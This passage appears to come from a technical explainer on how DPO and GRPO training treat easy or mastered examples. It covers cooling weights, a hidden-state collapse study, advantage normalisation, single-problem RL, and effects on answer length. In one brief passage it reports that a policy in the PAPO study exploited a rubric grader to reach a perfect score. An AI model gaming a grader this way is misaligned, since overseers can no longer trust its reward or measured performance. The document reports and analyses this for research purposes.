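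The modified loss multiplies the rejected response's term by a "cooling weight", which depends on the average log probability of that response's tokens. With the default settings, the weight is 0.88 at an average of −1, 0.5 at −3 and 0.05 at −6. At the start of training, when the margin is 0, a rejected response with an average of −6 gets a push of about 0.024 instead of 0.5.

When DPO has already widened a pair's margin by making the rejected response less likely, cooling works mainly by restoring the pull on the chosen response. Suppose the margin reached 4 entirely because the rejected response's log probability fell by 40, and its tokens now average a log probability of −6. Cooling also shrinks the rejected term inside the margin, so the margin drops to 0.19 and the pair's overall weight rises from 0.018 to 0.45. The push on the rejected response barely changes, from 0.018 to 0.021, but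 the pull on the chosen response becomes 25 times as strong.

The most direct evidence against easy negatives comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method. The full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match ones written by people. When Zhang and colleagues also let the model train on extremely easy negatives, the score fell to 137.4, below the 140.7 the model reached with no preference training. Replacing the adaptive cooling weight with a constant lowered the score by only 1.1 points, so excluding the easiest negatives seems to have mattered more than adjusting the weight of the others. However, the result concerns caption quality, and the study did not test adding the same number of hard negatives.

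Weakening the push against rejected responses may also make a model generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated DPO's updates into the part that makes the chosen response more likely and the part that makes the rejected one less likely. Later in training, the second part influenced behaviour outside the training distribution, which may help explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

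### A collapse that ranking accuracy misses

A preference loss can also damage a model through a change that affects the chosen and rejected responses almost equally. A language model represents the context as a vector, called the final hidden state, before it computes its logits. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* that preference training adds nearly the same vector to this state at every position, for every prompt and for both responses.

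If this shared shift lowers both responses' scores by 30, the difference between them stays the same, and so does any loss that depends only on the difference. In a real model, the shift affects each token somewhat differently, so the two scores don't fall by exactly the same amount. But in four runs that collapsed, the shift alone lowered the average log probability per token by 15 to 65 in both responses while changing the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7.

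The output layer turns the shared shift into a constant bonus for some tokens. Generation breaks down once one token's bonus exceeds the lead that more sensible tokens had in the base model. In the main Llama-2-7B run, the fragment "textt" received 89 percent of the probability that training had displaced, and 96 percent of sampled responses were degenerate. The model still gave the best response the highest score in 99.5 percent of 600 unseen lists.

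The tokens that took over here typically started 17 to 39 below the base model's most likely tokens in log probability, so this is not the squeezing effect, which favours tokens that were already likely. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues confirmed that the shift caused the collapse by adding it to an untrained base model, which then collapsed too. Adding random vectors of the same length did not have this effect. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from a collapsed model's logits cut degenerate responses on 60 prompts from 100 percent to none.

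The study covered 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters and used two datasets. One had 5,383 lists of four driving decisions ranked by how severe their consequences would be, and the other was UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Fourteen of the 17 lineages collapsed when trained on the driving lists for up to 18 passes, six times the basic three.

Those runs did not use standard DPO. Their loss scores a response by its average log probability per token, so it demands a much wider gap at each token before it stops pushing. The researchers compared this loss on UltraFeedback with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that also averages over tokens and has no reference model. For each loss they calculated the gap per token at which the push falls to about 1 percent of its initial strength:

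| Loss, Llama-2-7B at the basic budget | Gap per token where the push nearly stops | Degenerate responses | Responses preferred to the base model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |

The SimPO model did badly despite its low rate of degenerate responses because it often produced strings of unrelated words, which the repetition test did not catch. With three times the budget and all parameters trainable, SimPO also collapsed onto single tokens. DPO did not collapse even with the larger budget, although a smaller shared shift remained.

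This comparison comes close to testing continued training on mastered pairs, since a loss with a target gap of 42 keeps widening the gap long after the ranking is correct. On unseen data, ranking accuracy levelled off within 300 to 500 steps while the gap kept growing, eventually tripling or quadrupling. But each run trained on easy and hard pairs together, so the study does not show that the easy ones contributed more to the shift. So far, the collapse and the falling probability of chosen responses are known effects of long preference training in general. The evidence that easy pairs are worse covers only the squeezing effect and comes from the captioning ablation and the toy test with improbable classes.

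Ranking accuracy can be a misleading guide to the quality of a model's responses. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues compared 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback (separate from the 17 lineages). For each run, they measured how accurately it ranked unseen pairs and how often an outside reward model preferred its responses to the base model's on 300 prompts. Runs that ranked pairs more accurately tended to have their responses preferred less often, with a rank correlation of −0.78, or −0.79 using a second reward model.

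Much of that correlation may reflect differences between loss functions, because the runs included DPO, SimPO and several others. A comparison within one method is more informative. The researchers trained a public SFT model with SimPO's official settings, and again for three times as long. Ranking accuracy was 67 percent in the shorter run and 75 percent in the longer one, but the share of responses that the reward model scored above the starting model's fell from 63 to 34 percent. No single token dominated the output in either run, so a model's responses can get worse without that kind of collapse.

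To prevent the collapse, the researchers subtracted the shared shift from the rejected responses' hidden states when computing the loss. They also penalised the shift's length, its largest effects on the vocabulary, or both, and kept an SFT term for the best response. This prevented collapse in four base models at up to three times the basic budget, and ranking accuracy was still between 94 and 96 percent. No single token gained more than 20 percent of the displaced probability.

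The SFT term alone was less effective than the full method at keeping displaced probability from collecting on one token. In Llama-2 at three times the budget, 71 percent of it still went to a single token. Only 2 percent of that model's responses were degenerate, however, compared with 6 to 12 percent under the full method, because the SFT term can confine the collapse to positions after the answer has ended. On UltraFeedback, the outside reward model scored the two approaches' responses above the base model's at nearly equal rates, 64 and 65 percent. The full method also has limits. At six times the budget, the displaced probability shifted to other outlets in two OLMo models, and an additional penalty fixed the problem in only one of them.

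## What does reinforcement learning do with problems the model nearly always solves?

DPO keeps updating the policy on pairs it already ranks correctly, though by smaller and smaller amounts. GRPO can stop learning from a problem completely, because a group of rollouts that are all correct gives it no differences to learn from. But if the rewards are graded and nearly equal, GRPO can give a trivial difference as much weight as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

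### Three groups of eight rollouts

In GRPO, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The table also shows the advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, as in the variant Dr. GRPO.

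| Rewards in a group of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven at 1, one at 0 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 and −2.65 | +0.125 and −0.875 |
| Four at 0.92, four at 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | +1 and −1 | +0.01 and −0.01 |
| Four at 1, four at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |

When all eight answers in a group are correct, the reward has no effect on the policy. This happens in about two thirds of groups when the model's success rate is 95 percent, and in 92 percent of groups when it is 99 percent. If the recipe includes a KL penalty, the penalty still pulls the policy back toward the reference model, so training on these groups would tend to undo earlier changes.

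When one answer of the eight is wrong, it gets an advantage seven times as large as each correct answer's, with the opposite sign. The advantages therefore add up to zero, which limits what GRPO can teach about style. Suppose all eight answers to the rice question open with "Great question!" and one then gets the sum wrong. The seven correct answers push the greeting up by 0.38 each and the wrong one pushes it down by 2.65, so the pushes cancel. (The original GRPO loss also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, in which case they cancel exactly only if the rollouts are equally long.)

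GRPO has no direct way to strengthen a mannerism that every rollout shares. It can strengthen one that varies between rollouts and tends to accompany higher reward. For example, if the only wrong answer is also the only one without a greeting, GRPO strongly reinforces the greeting. Such coincidences should mostly cancel out over many problems if greetings are unrelated to correctness.

### When only style separates the answers

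The group with rewards of 0.92 and 0.90 gets the same advantages as the one with four right and four wrong answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that when a group contains only two reward values, the advantages depend on the share of rollouts at each value and not on the gap between them. With two rollouts per prompt, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026).

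Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.02 for bulleted steps, and half of the eight rollouts use bullets. If all eight answers are correct, the advantage is +1 with bullets and −1 without, a gap of 2. On a harder problem, half of the answers might be correct, with bullets equally common among right and wrong ones. The standard deviation is then about 0.5, so bullets change the advantage by only 0.04, one-fiftieth as much as on the mastered problem. Without dividing by the standard deviation, bullets would change the advantage by 0.02 on both problems.

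This is a reason to expect easy problems to change a model's style more than hard ones do. Reducing the bonus from 0.02 to 0.002 would not help much, because the standard deviation of the rewards in an all-correct group would also fall to a tenth. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses the reverse case, in which all of an agent's attempts at a task fail. There, too, a bonus that adds little to the total reward can dominate the advantage. The small length reward in Li and colleagues' grade-school run could have had the same effect on all-correct groups whose answers varied in length.

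The argument holds only if the grader consistently favours one style. Dividing by a small standard deviation in GRPO also amplifies random errors in the scores, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this makes the updates for such prompts noisier. But random errors favour bullets in one group and plain prose in the next, while a grader that always scores bullets slightly higher pushes the model in the same direction every time. The advantages set only how much each response counts, as *SetGRPO* (2026) notes. The direction of the update depends on how the responses differ, including many accidental differences besides the bullets.

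Near-ties seem to be common when a language model grades responses against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that every response scored at least 0.8 in about 75 percent of groups in a late-2026 training run. Exact ties can be rare. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that, with eight responses per prompt, only 5.8 percent of response pairs tied on medical questions and 20.6 percent on science questions. But a high rubric score does not prove mastery. In *PAPO* (2026), a rubric-based score for mathematical reasoning rose to 1.0 because the policy had learned to exploit the grader.

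*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the division with graded rewards from a reward model trained on preferences. Removing the division raised the model's win rates on two chat benchmarks and made its responses more varied. Removing it had little effect when the reward was whether a mathematics answer was correct.

These results fit the idea that the division gives trivial differences too much influence. But they compare whole training runs, so they do not show that easy prompts caused the damage or that it took the form of mannerisms.

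In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only on easy problems, using about 4,300 MATH problems that the starting model had solved in eight out of eight attempts. They added a second score to the reward for correctness. When that score came from a reward model, average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 38.7 percent under ordinary GRPO to 40.2 percent for Qwen3-4B, and from 28.9 to 29.6 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. When it came from a judge rating how much each solution differed from the others, accuracy fell to 35.1 and 28.0 percent, slightly below both models' scores before training. A secondary preference can therefore help or harm a model when nothing else separates its answers. The comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models also learned the formatting that the reward model scores highly.

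### The weight of an easy problem

When rewards are only 1 or 0, dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each problem counts. Let *p* be the policy's success rate on a problem. Without the division, the average update is proportional to the gradient of *p*, so the training objective is just the success rate. The reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so in large groups the division multiplies the problem's update by 1/√(p(1 − p)).

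This difficulty weight is 2 at a success rate of 50 percent, about 4.6 at 95 percent and about 10 at 99 percent. It rises equally for hard problems and is also about 4.6 at 5 percent.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives an easy problem more weight, but its update is still smaller than that of a problem solved half the time, because a success rate near 1 has little room to rise and its gradient is small. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works this out for a simple policy in which one adjustable number controls the success rate *p* on each problem. The gradient of *p* is then p(1 − p), and dividing it by the standard deviation gives an update of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a success rate of 50 percent and about 0.22 at 95 percent. The easier problem's update is therefore about 44 percent as large as the other's with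 the division, and 19 percent as large without it. In groups of eight answers, the division raises this share only from 19 to about 25 percent, because most of the easy problem's groups are all correct and contribute nothing.

Bay and Yearick also applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The model solved 7.2 percent of the problems on every attempt. If it answered each problem eight times, 44 percent of the problems would produce no reward-driven update because the eight answers would be all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick then simulated training on 6,000 problems with the same spread of difficulty. Problems with success rates below 10 percent or above 90 percent received 17.0 percent of the total update with the division and 14.3 percent without it.

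In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues had proposed dropping the division because they thought it gave very easy and very hard problems too much weight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), also drops the division by response length. But the extra weight helps on hard problems. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it.

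The division can also affect how confident a model sounds. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict partly random outcomes. Their predictions became overconfident with the division but stayed well calibrated without it. The reward itself did not encourage this change, although the study varied the method, not the difficulty of the examples.

Another distortion remains in both versions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, show that GRPO misjudges advantages in the groups that do produce an update. If a problem has a success rate of 95 percent, a group of eight with any failure has a mean reward of at most 0.875, which is below the true rate. Correct answers therefore get too much credit, and wrong ones are penalized too little. Measured against the true rate and without the division, a correct answer should have an advantage of 0.05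 and a wrong one −0.95, but in a group with exactly one failure they get 0.125 and −0.875.

The bias disappears in an average over all groups, including the all-correct ones, but the division does not remove it from the other groups. Yang, Chen and colleagues warn that the bias can lead the policy to over-exploit easy problems, and they report better scores on five mathematics benchmarks after correcting for difficulty. The excess credit does not necessarily reinforce the policy's mannerisms, because the advantages still add up to zero, so the effect of anything that all the answers share cancels out.

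### Two thousand steps on one problem

The most extreme test of continued training used a single mathematics problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight answers to each copy. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.0 percent on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems. Training on one well-chosen problem raised the score to about 74 percent, close to the result of training on 1,209 problems.

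Test accuracy kept improving long after the model had learned to solve the training problem. With one training problem, training accuracy was close to 100 percent before step 100, but average accuracy on six test sets rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With a second problem, average test accuracy rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization.

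The first example was a little harder than it looks. It asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The precise answer is about 12.7, but the dataset's label is 12.8. The starting model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8 percent of samples and 12.8 in only 6.3 percent. The model could already carry out most of the method, but at first the checker would have marked nearly all of its answers wrong.

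After the model had learned to give 12.8, a few failures could still drive the updates. Each step used 1,024 rollouts, so a failure rate of 0.5 percent would mean about five failures per step. If these were all in different groups, each would get an advantage of −2.65.

The loss also included an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens and still applies when every answer is correct. Accuracy improved little after about step 150 without this bonus. Adding it raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, and raising the sampling temperature, which makes rollouts more varied, added 0.8 points. The bonus may have worked partly by producing more failures to learn from.

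Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the loss to see which ones mattered:

| What drove training on the first example | Best MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 36.0% |
| KL penalty and weight decay only | 39.0% |
| Entropy bonus only | 63.4% |
| Reward-driven updates only | 71.8% |
| Full loss | 74.8% |
| Full loss, with 929725 as the "correct" answer | 64.4% |

The KL penalty and weight decay (a pull of the parameters toward zero) did almost nothing by themselves. The model gained about 27 points from the entropy bonus with no reward, and about as much when the answer marked correct was absurd. So it could improve a great deal without learning any mathematics from the example.

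The improvement may come mostly from changes in how the model presented its answers. In one test response before training, the model repeated a stray word and never gave a final answer. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, attribute most of the reported gain to corrected formatting rather than better reasoning. Wang and colleagues also attribute much of the improvement to formatting for some examples and for training on the full dataset, but they found a clear gain beyond formatting with the sail problem.

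Even if format correction explains most of the gain, the experiment is still relevant to side effects, because repeated training on one problem changed how the model answered others. For the second example, more than half of the gain in average accuracy seems to have come after step 500, when the model had already mastered that example. If format correction explains most of that later gain, the model's presentation must have kept changing after mastery.

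Wang and colleagues also saw changes in style that were not obviously useful. After about 1,300 steps on the sail problem, the model's answers to it became much longer. By step 1,860, it was mixing the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages. The checker tested only whether the final answer was 12.8, so it did not penalize the unintelligible text. Responses to test problems stayed readable, but more of them contained the words "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate". In the run on 1,209 problems, these words became slightly less common.

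So the model's style changed after it had mastered the example, and part of the change carried over to other problems. But this case was unusual, because Wang and colleagues sampled the sail problem more than a million times before the model's answers to it broke down, and the entropy bonus encouraged variety throughout. The larger dataset used for comparison also differed in both the number of problems and their difficulty, so mastery alone may not explain the extra rechecking.

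### Three ways to get more from mastered problems

Three studies from 2026 tried to make mastered problems useful again. Each supplied a contrast that the correctness reward no longer provided. Their main results, in percent, come from different benchmarks and should not be compared across rows:

| Study and model | Added contrast | Before training | Ordinary training on the same problems | With the added contrast |
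|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Start from a failed attempt | 40.6 | 40.7 (Dr. GRPO) | 44.5 |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Insert wrong solutions | 35.8 | 38.7 (GRPO) | 41.2 |
| Hiss and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Rank the correct solutions | 67.8 | 68.1 (SFT) | 75.5 |

Kim and colleagues used the 2,147 MATH problems that their model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they took a failed attempt and cut it off at a point from which the model would recover about half the time. They then trained the model to finish these partial attempts, which turned easy problems into medium-difficulty ones. This worked about as well as training on the same number of new medium-difficulty problems, which reached 44.0 percent. Cutting every failed attempt off at its midpoint reached 44.3 percent, nearly as good as choosing the cutoff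 by recovery rate.

The training also changed how readily the model abandoned a line of reasoning. When Kim and colleagues gave each model the first 30 percent of a wrong solution, accuracy fell by 12.0 points for the original model and 6.5 points for the trained one. The first 30 percent of a correct solution raised accuracy by 20.0 points for the original model but only 12.1 for the trained one. The trained model was better at recovering from mistakes but less likely to follow a good start. This side effect came from the altered problems, since ordinary training on the same 2,147 problems produced a model whose accuracy fell by 13.1 points after a wrong start, much like the original's.

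Yang, Wang and colleagues changed the rollouts rather than the problems. They asked the policy to write wrong solutions on purpose, then replaced two of the eight rollouts in each all-correct group with them. Each of the six correct solutions then has an advantage of +0.58, and each of the two wrong ones has −1.73. This raised average accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B. The wrong solutions needed wrong reasoning as well as a wrong answer. When the researchers changed only the final answer of a correct solution, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell to 33.4 percent, perhaps because training then penalized sound reasoning.

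Ordinary GRPO also improved Qwen3-4B by 3.0 points on these supposedly exhausted problems. One likely reason is that the model can still fail during training on a problem it previously solved eight times out of eight. If its true success rate on a problem is 90 percent, it will solve it in all eight attempts 43 percent of the time.

The same study tested what happens if training rewards everything in a mastered answer. When calculating the advantages, the researchers added imaginary rollouts with a reward of 0 to each all-correct group. With two such rollouts, all eight real answers get an advantage of about +0.47. No real answer has a negative advantage, so the effects on features that all the answers share no longer cancel out, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it already does.

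This did worse than ordinary GRPO for Qwen3-4B at every setting. Average accuracy ranged from 32.4 to 36.6 percent, and with eight imaginary entries, accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition fell from 27.4 to 3.7 percent. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, hardly changed. In the smaller model, three imaginary entries raised average accuracy from 28.9 to 30.7 percent. Reinforcing mastered answers indiscriminately can therefore be harmful, but it isn't always, and it mainly harmed the larger model's reasoning.

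Hiss and colleagues looked for differences among correct answers. They sampled eight solutions per problem, kept only problems for which all eight were correct, and ranked the solutions in several ways. One ranking came from the model's own judgements, another from a stronger model, and a third favoured low-entropy solutions, whose tokens the model was most certain about. They trained with DPO on the best and worst solutions, or with a ranking loss combined with SFT on the best one. Their study therefore tests preference training on mastered problems, but does not test GRPO.

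On long sums of large numbers, training on the easy cases with the low-entropy ranking raised accuracy from 10.6 to 29.3 percent, compared with 19.4 percent for SFT. The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, depended much more on who did the ranking:

| Ranking of correct GSM8K solutions | DPO | Ranking loss with SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| Low entropy | 71.2% | 70.5% |
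| Random | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| The model's own judgement | 69.3% | 55.4% |

The model started at 67.8 percent, so training on its own judgements with the ranking loss lowered its score by 12.4 points, even though every training solution was correct. Random rankings lowered it by only 3.3 points under the same loss, which suggests that the model's judgements were systematically misleading. They tended to disagree with the stronger model's, with an average rank correlation of −0.20. DPO was much less sensitive, and Hiss and colleagues think its tie to the reference model may have protected it.

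The gains may also depend on how much fine-tuning the model has already had. An instruction-tuned version of the same model started at 84.3 percent on GSM8K. DPO with the stronger model's ranking barely changed that score, and the low-entropy ranking lowered it to 82.1 percent. Hiss and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had already made the model's answers low in entropy, so training to lower entropy further optimized the proxy more than the quality of the solutions.

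## Do easy examples make answers longer?

Preference training often makes a model's answers longer. In RLVR on mathematics problems, reasoning models often write more as training proceeds, but training on problems they can already solve at least some of the time tends to shorten their answers. The role of easy examples is clearer in RLVR because several experiments have compared problems of different difficulty, whereas the main experiments on length in DPO used easy and hard pairs together.

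### A four-token gap becomes a doubling

When people compare two answers, the one they choose tends to be slightly longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in two public datasets in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviation in length, which was about 74 tokens in the dialogues and 14 in the summaries.

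After DPO on these pairs, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. Its answers were longer than both the chosen and the rejected ones, so it had gone well beyond copying the preferred length. The answers grew longer as the researchers lowered β, the setting that keeps the trained model close to the reference model.

DPO's implicit reward helps explain this. On the dataset's own answers, the reward hardly depended on length. On answers that the trained models wrote, length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variation in reward. The training data limited the preference for length only on answers that resembled the data.

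In a run of two epochs on the dialogues, the model's answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of the first epoch. Its win rate against the dataset's chosen answers, judged by GPT-4, also peaked in that period, but length kept rising afterward. The later rise fits the worry about easy examples, because training continued to lengthen answers after it had stopped improving them. But repeated training on mastered pairs can't explain the initial increase, because by then the model had seen at most a tenth of the pairs, each of them once.

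Park and colleagues reduced the effect by adding a length term to each pair's margin. At 0.01 per token, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1 and a weight of 0.27, instead of 0 and 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the starting weight is 0.73. A pair that could be ranked correctly by length alone therefore gets less weight, as if the model had already partly learned it. With this term, answers stayed much closer in length to the SFT model's. In a two-epoch run with a stronger term, the final model had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO and wrote answers almost half as long. Pairs in which the chosen answer is longer therefore seem to drive the growth in length, but Park and colleagues selected them by length, not by how well the model already ranked them.

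### Weaker models lean more on length

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They then measured how much length explained the implicit reward of each model's own answers. Length explained much more of the reward for the smallest model than for the two larger ones, and more when training kept the policy close to the reference model. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change during training, relies on simple features such as length.

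This can be consistent with the finding that answers were longest when β was low and the policy was free to move, because one study measured answer length and the other measured how much of the change in the model was due to length. A tightly restrained policy may change only a little, mostly by writing more, while a loosely restrained one can write much more and also change in many other ways.

In this study, larger models relied on length less than smaller ones. Larger models usually rank more pairs correctly, so one might expect them to rely on length more if mastered pairs were the main cause of long answers. The result is only weak evidence against that explanation, because models of different sizes also differ in what they can learn from the hard pairs.

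### Balancing the two responses

DPO tends to lower the rejected response's probability faster than it raises the chosen one's. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, tried to correct this imbalance by multiplying the coefficient on the chosen response by a ratio that grows as the model comes to favour that response, up to a maximum of 2.

AdaDPO's correction is largest for easy pairs. For example, when a pair of 200-token responses reaches a margin of 4 under ordinary DPO with β at 0.1, their log probabilities have moved apart by 0.2 per token, so the ratio is e^0.2, or about 1.22. With β at 0.01, the same margin requires a gap of 2 per token, and the ratio reaches the ceiling. AdaDPO therefore shifts the balance within mastered pairs toward the chosen response. If answers were long because of the pull toward chosen responses in easy pairs, this shift should tend to make them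 longer.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and a single epoch. They trained each method at 16 settings, combining four learning rates with four values of β. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, AdaDPO wrote shorter answers than DPO in 12 of the 16 settings. It had a higher raw win rate in nine settings. It had a higher length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, in 13. The best setting for each method gave these results:

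| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.5% | 28.8% | 1,976 |
| DPO | 46.4% | 44.5% | 1,933 |
| AdaDPO | 48.3% | 46.1% | 1,908 |

The difference in length between the best models is about 1 percent. In a separate test with β at 0.01, changing only AdaDPO's ceiling and choosing the better of two learning rates moved the average length between 1,772 and 1,979, with no steady trend. The 12 settings out of 16 are better evidence, although all 16 share a model and a dataset and so are not independent tests. Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO's imbalance contributes to its length bias. The results fit that conclusion but leave the size of the contribution unclear.

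The best model from each method also wrote slightly shorter answers than the model it started from, so DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. One possible reason is that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was already a finished assistant that wrote long answers, whereas the earlier studies started from models trained to imitate short dialogues and summaries.

All three studies mixed easy and hard pairs. A first check would be to sort the pairs by margin and see where the chosen answers are longest relative to the rejected ones. Clearly better answers may be longer because they are more complete, in which case the length bias would be strongest in the easy pairs. But people may also choose the longer answer when two are about equally good. The bias would then be strongest in the hard pairs, and removing the easy ones could make the model more long-winded.

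### Why solvable problems shorten answers

The evidence on RLVR starts from the observation that a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 3,518 tokens in its correct answers on MATH-500 and 11,519 in its incorrect ones. Part of that gap must come from problem difficulty, since harder problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

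Fatemi and colleagues also argue that the training algorithm itself links length to success. Their main example is PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older relative of GRPO that uses a second network to predict the reward from each point in a response. With a common setting, the final reward's effects on all the tokens in a long response add up to about 20 times the reward, regardless of the response's length. The average effect per token is therefore about 20 times the reward, divided by the number of tokens.

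Ignoring the predicted reward, a correct answer with a reward of 1 gets an average push of 0.02 per token if it has 1,000 tokens and 0.01 if it has 2,000. At those lengths, a wrong answer with a penalty of −0.5 gets −0.01 and −0.005 respectively. PPO therefore reinforces tokens most strongly in short correct answers and discourages them least in long wrong answers. The original version of GRPO has a similar effect because it also divides by response length, but only when a group contains both right and wrong answers.

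The experiments mostly matched this account. When the researchers ran PPO on four olympiad problems that the small model never solved, its answers grew longer. They also built three sets of four problems from the 2024 AIME, which the model solved 16, 25 and 37.5 percent of the time on average. Answers became shorter on all three sets as accuracy improved, with both PPO and GRPO. So problems didn't have to be easy to shorten answers, as long as the model sometimes solved them.

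A second phase of PPO on just eight problems, taken from the hardest level of MATH, shortened the small model's answers to a wide range of questions:

| Benchmark | Length before (tokens) | Length after (tokens) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,842 | 1,965 | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 | 6,752 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 | 2,936 | 70.6% | 69.4% |
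| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 | 821 | 40.6% | 53.1% |

Fatemi and colleagues chose the checkpoint for its short answers and reasonable accuracy, so the table shows what such training can achieve, not what it does on average. Accuracy fell by one to three points on each mathematics benchmark. The large gain was on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions about science, engineering and mathematics. Training on eight mathematics problems had also changed the length of answers in other subjects.

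When Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on eight MATH problems with GRPO, this effect ended once the model solved all of them consistently. The reward-driven loss dropped to zero, and progress stalled. They argue that PPO can still shorten answers then, because its second network tends to underestimate the reward for a problem the model always solves. Every correct answer therefore still counts as slightly better than expected.

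### Keeping moderately easy problems

Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, suspected that the usual practice of removing easy problems from RLVR makes reasoning models verbose, since the problems that remain need longer solutions. They kept moderately easy problems, gave them a larger share of the data than usual, and trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on the mixture with GRPO. In a second stage, they trained the model on about 14,500 harder problems. They limited responses to about 16,000 tokens in both stages, but allowed up to 42,000 in the final evaluation:

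| Benchmark | Length at the start | After the easier stage | After the harder stage | Accuracy at the three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 21,090 | 10,604 | 9,368 | 73.3%, 60.0%, 70.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8,882 | 6,926 | 6,290 | 67.2%, 63.6%, 70.2% |
| MATH-500 | 5,466 | 3,575 | 3,162 | 97.6%, 95.0%, 95.2% |
| GSM-Plus (grade school) | 1,792 | 2,124 | 1,893 | 89.1%, 89.2%, 89.0% |

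On AIME 2025, the final model's answers were less than half as long as the original's, and its score was 3.3 points lower, or one problem out of 30. After the easier stage alone, the model was four problems behind the original. However, small differences on this test are unreliable. During training, the researchers measured about 70 percent accuracy at the end of the easier stage, even though the model was then limited to 16,000 tokens.

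Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the result about mastered examples. The researchers removed every problem that the starting model solved in all 16 attempts, leaving only problems it had failed at least once. They also gave no reward to answers cut off by the token limit, which more than 15 percent of responses hit at the start of training. The training therefore penalized very long answers directly, whatever the mix of problems.

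The benchmark results suggest that the limit mattered. AIME answers, which originally averaged well over 16,000 tokens, shrank by half in the easier stage, while answers to the grade-school problems grew by 19 percent. If the easy problems had simply taught the model to be brief, we would expect the grade-school answers to shrink too. But answers on MATH-500, most of which were already far below the limit, also shrank by 35 percent. The model may have learned a more general habit from the limit, or the easy problems may have had their own effect. Bounhar and colleagues did not report a run with the same limit but without the easy problems, which could separate these explanations.

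### Direct answers and verbose filler

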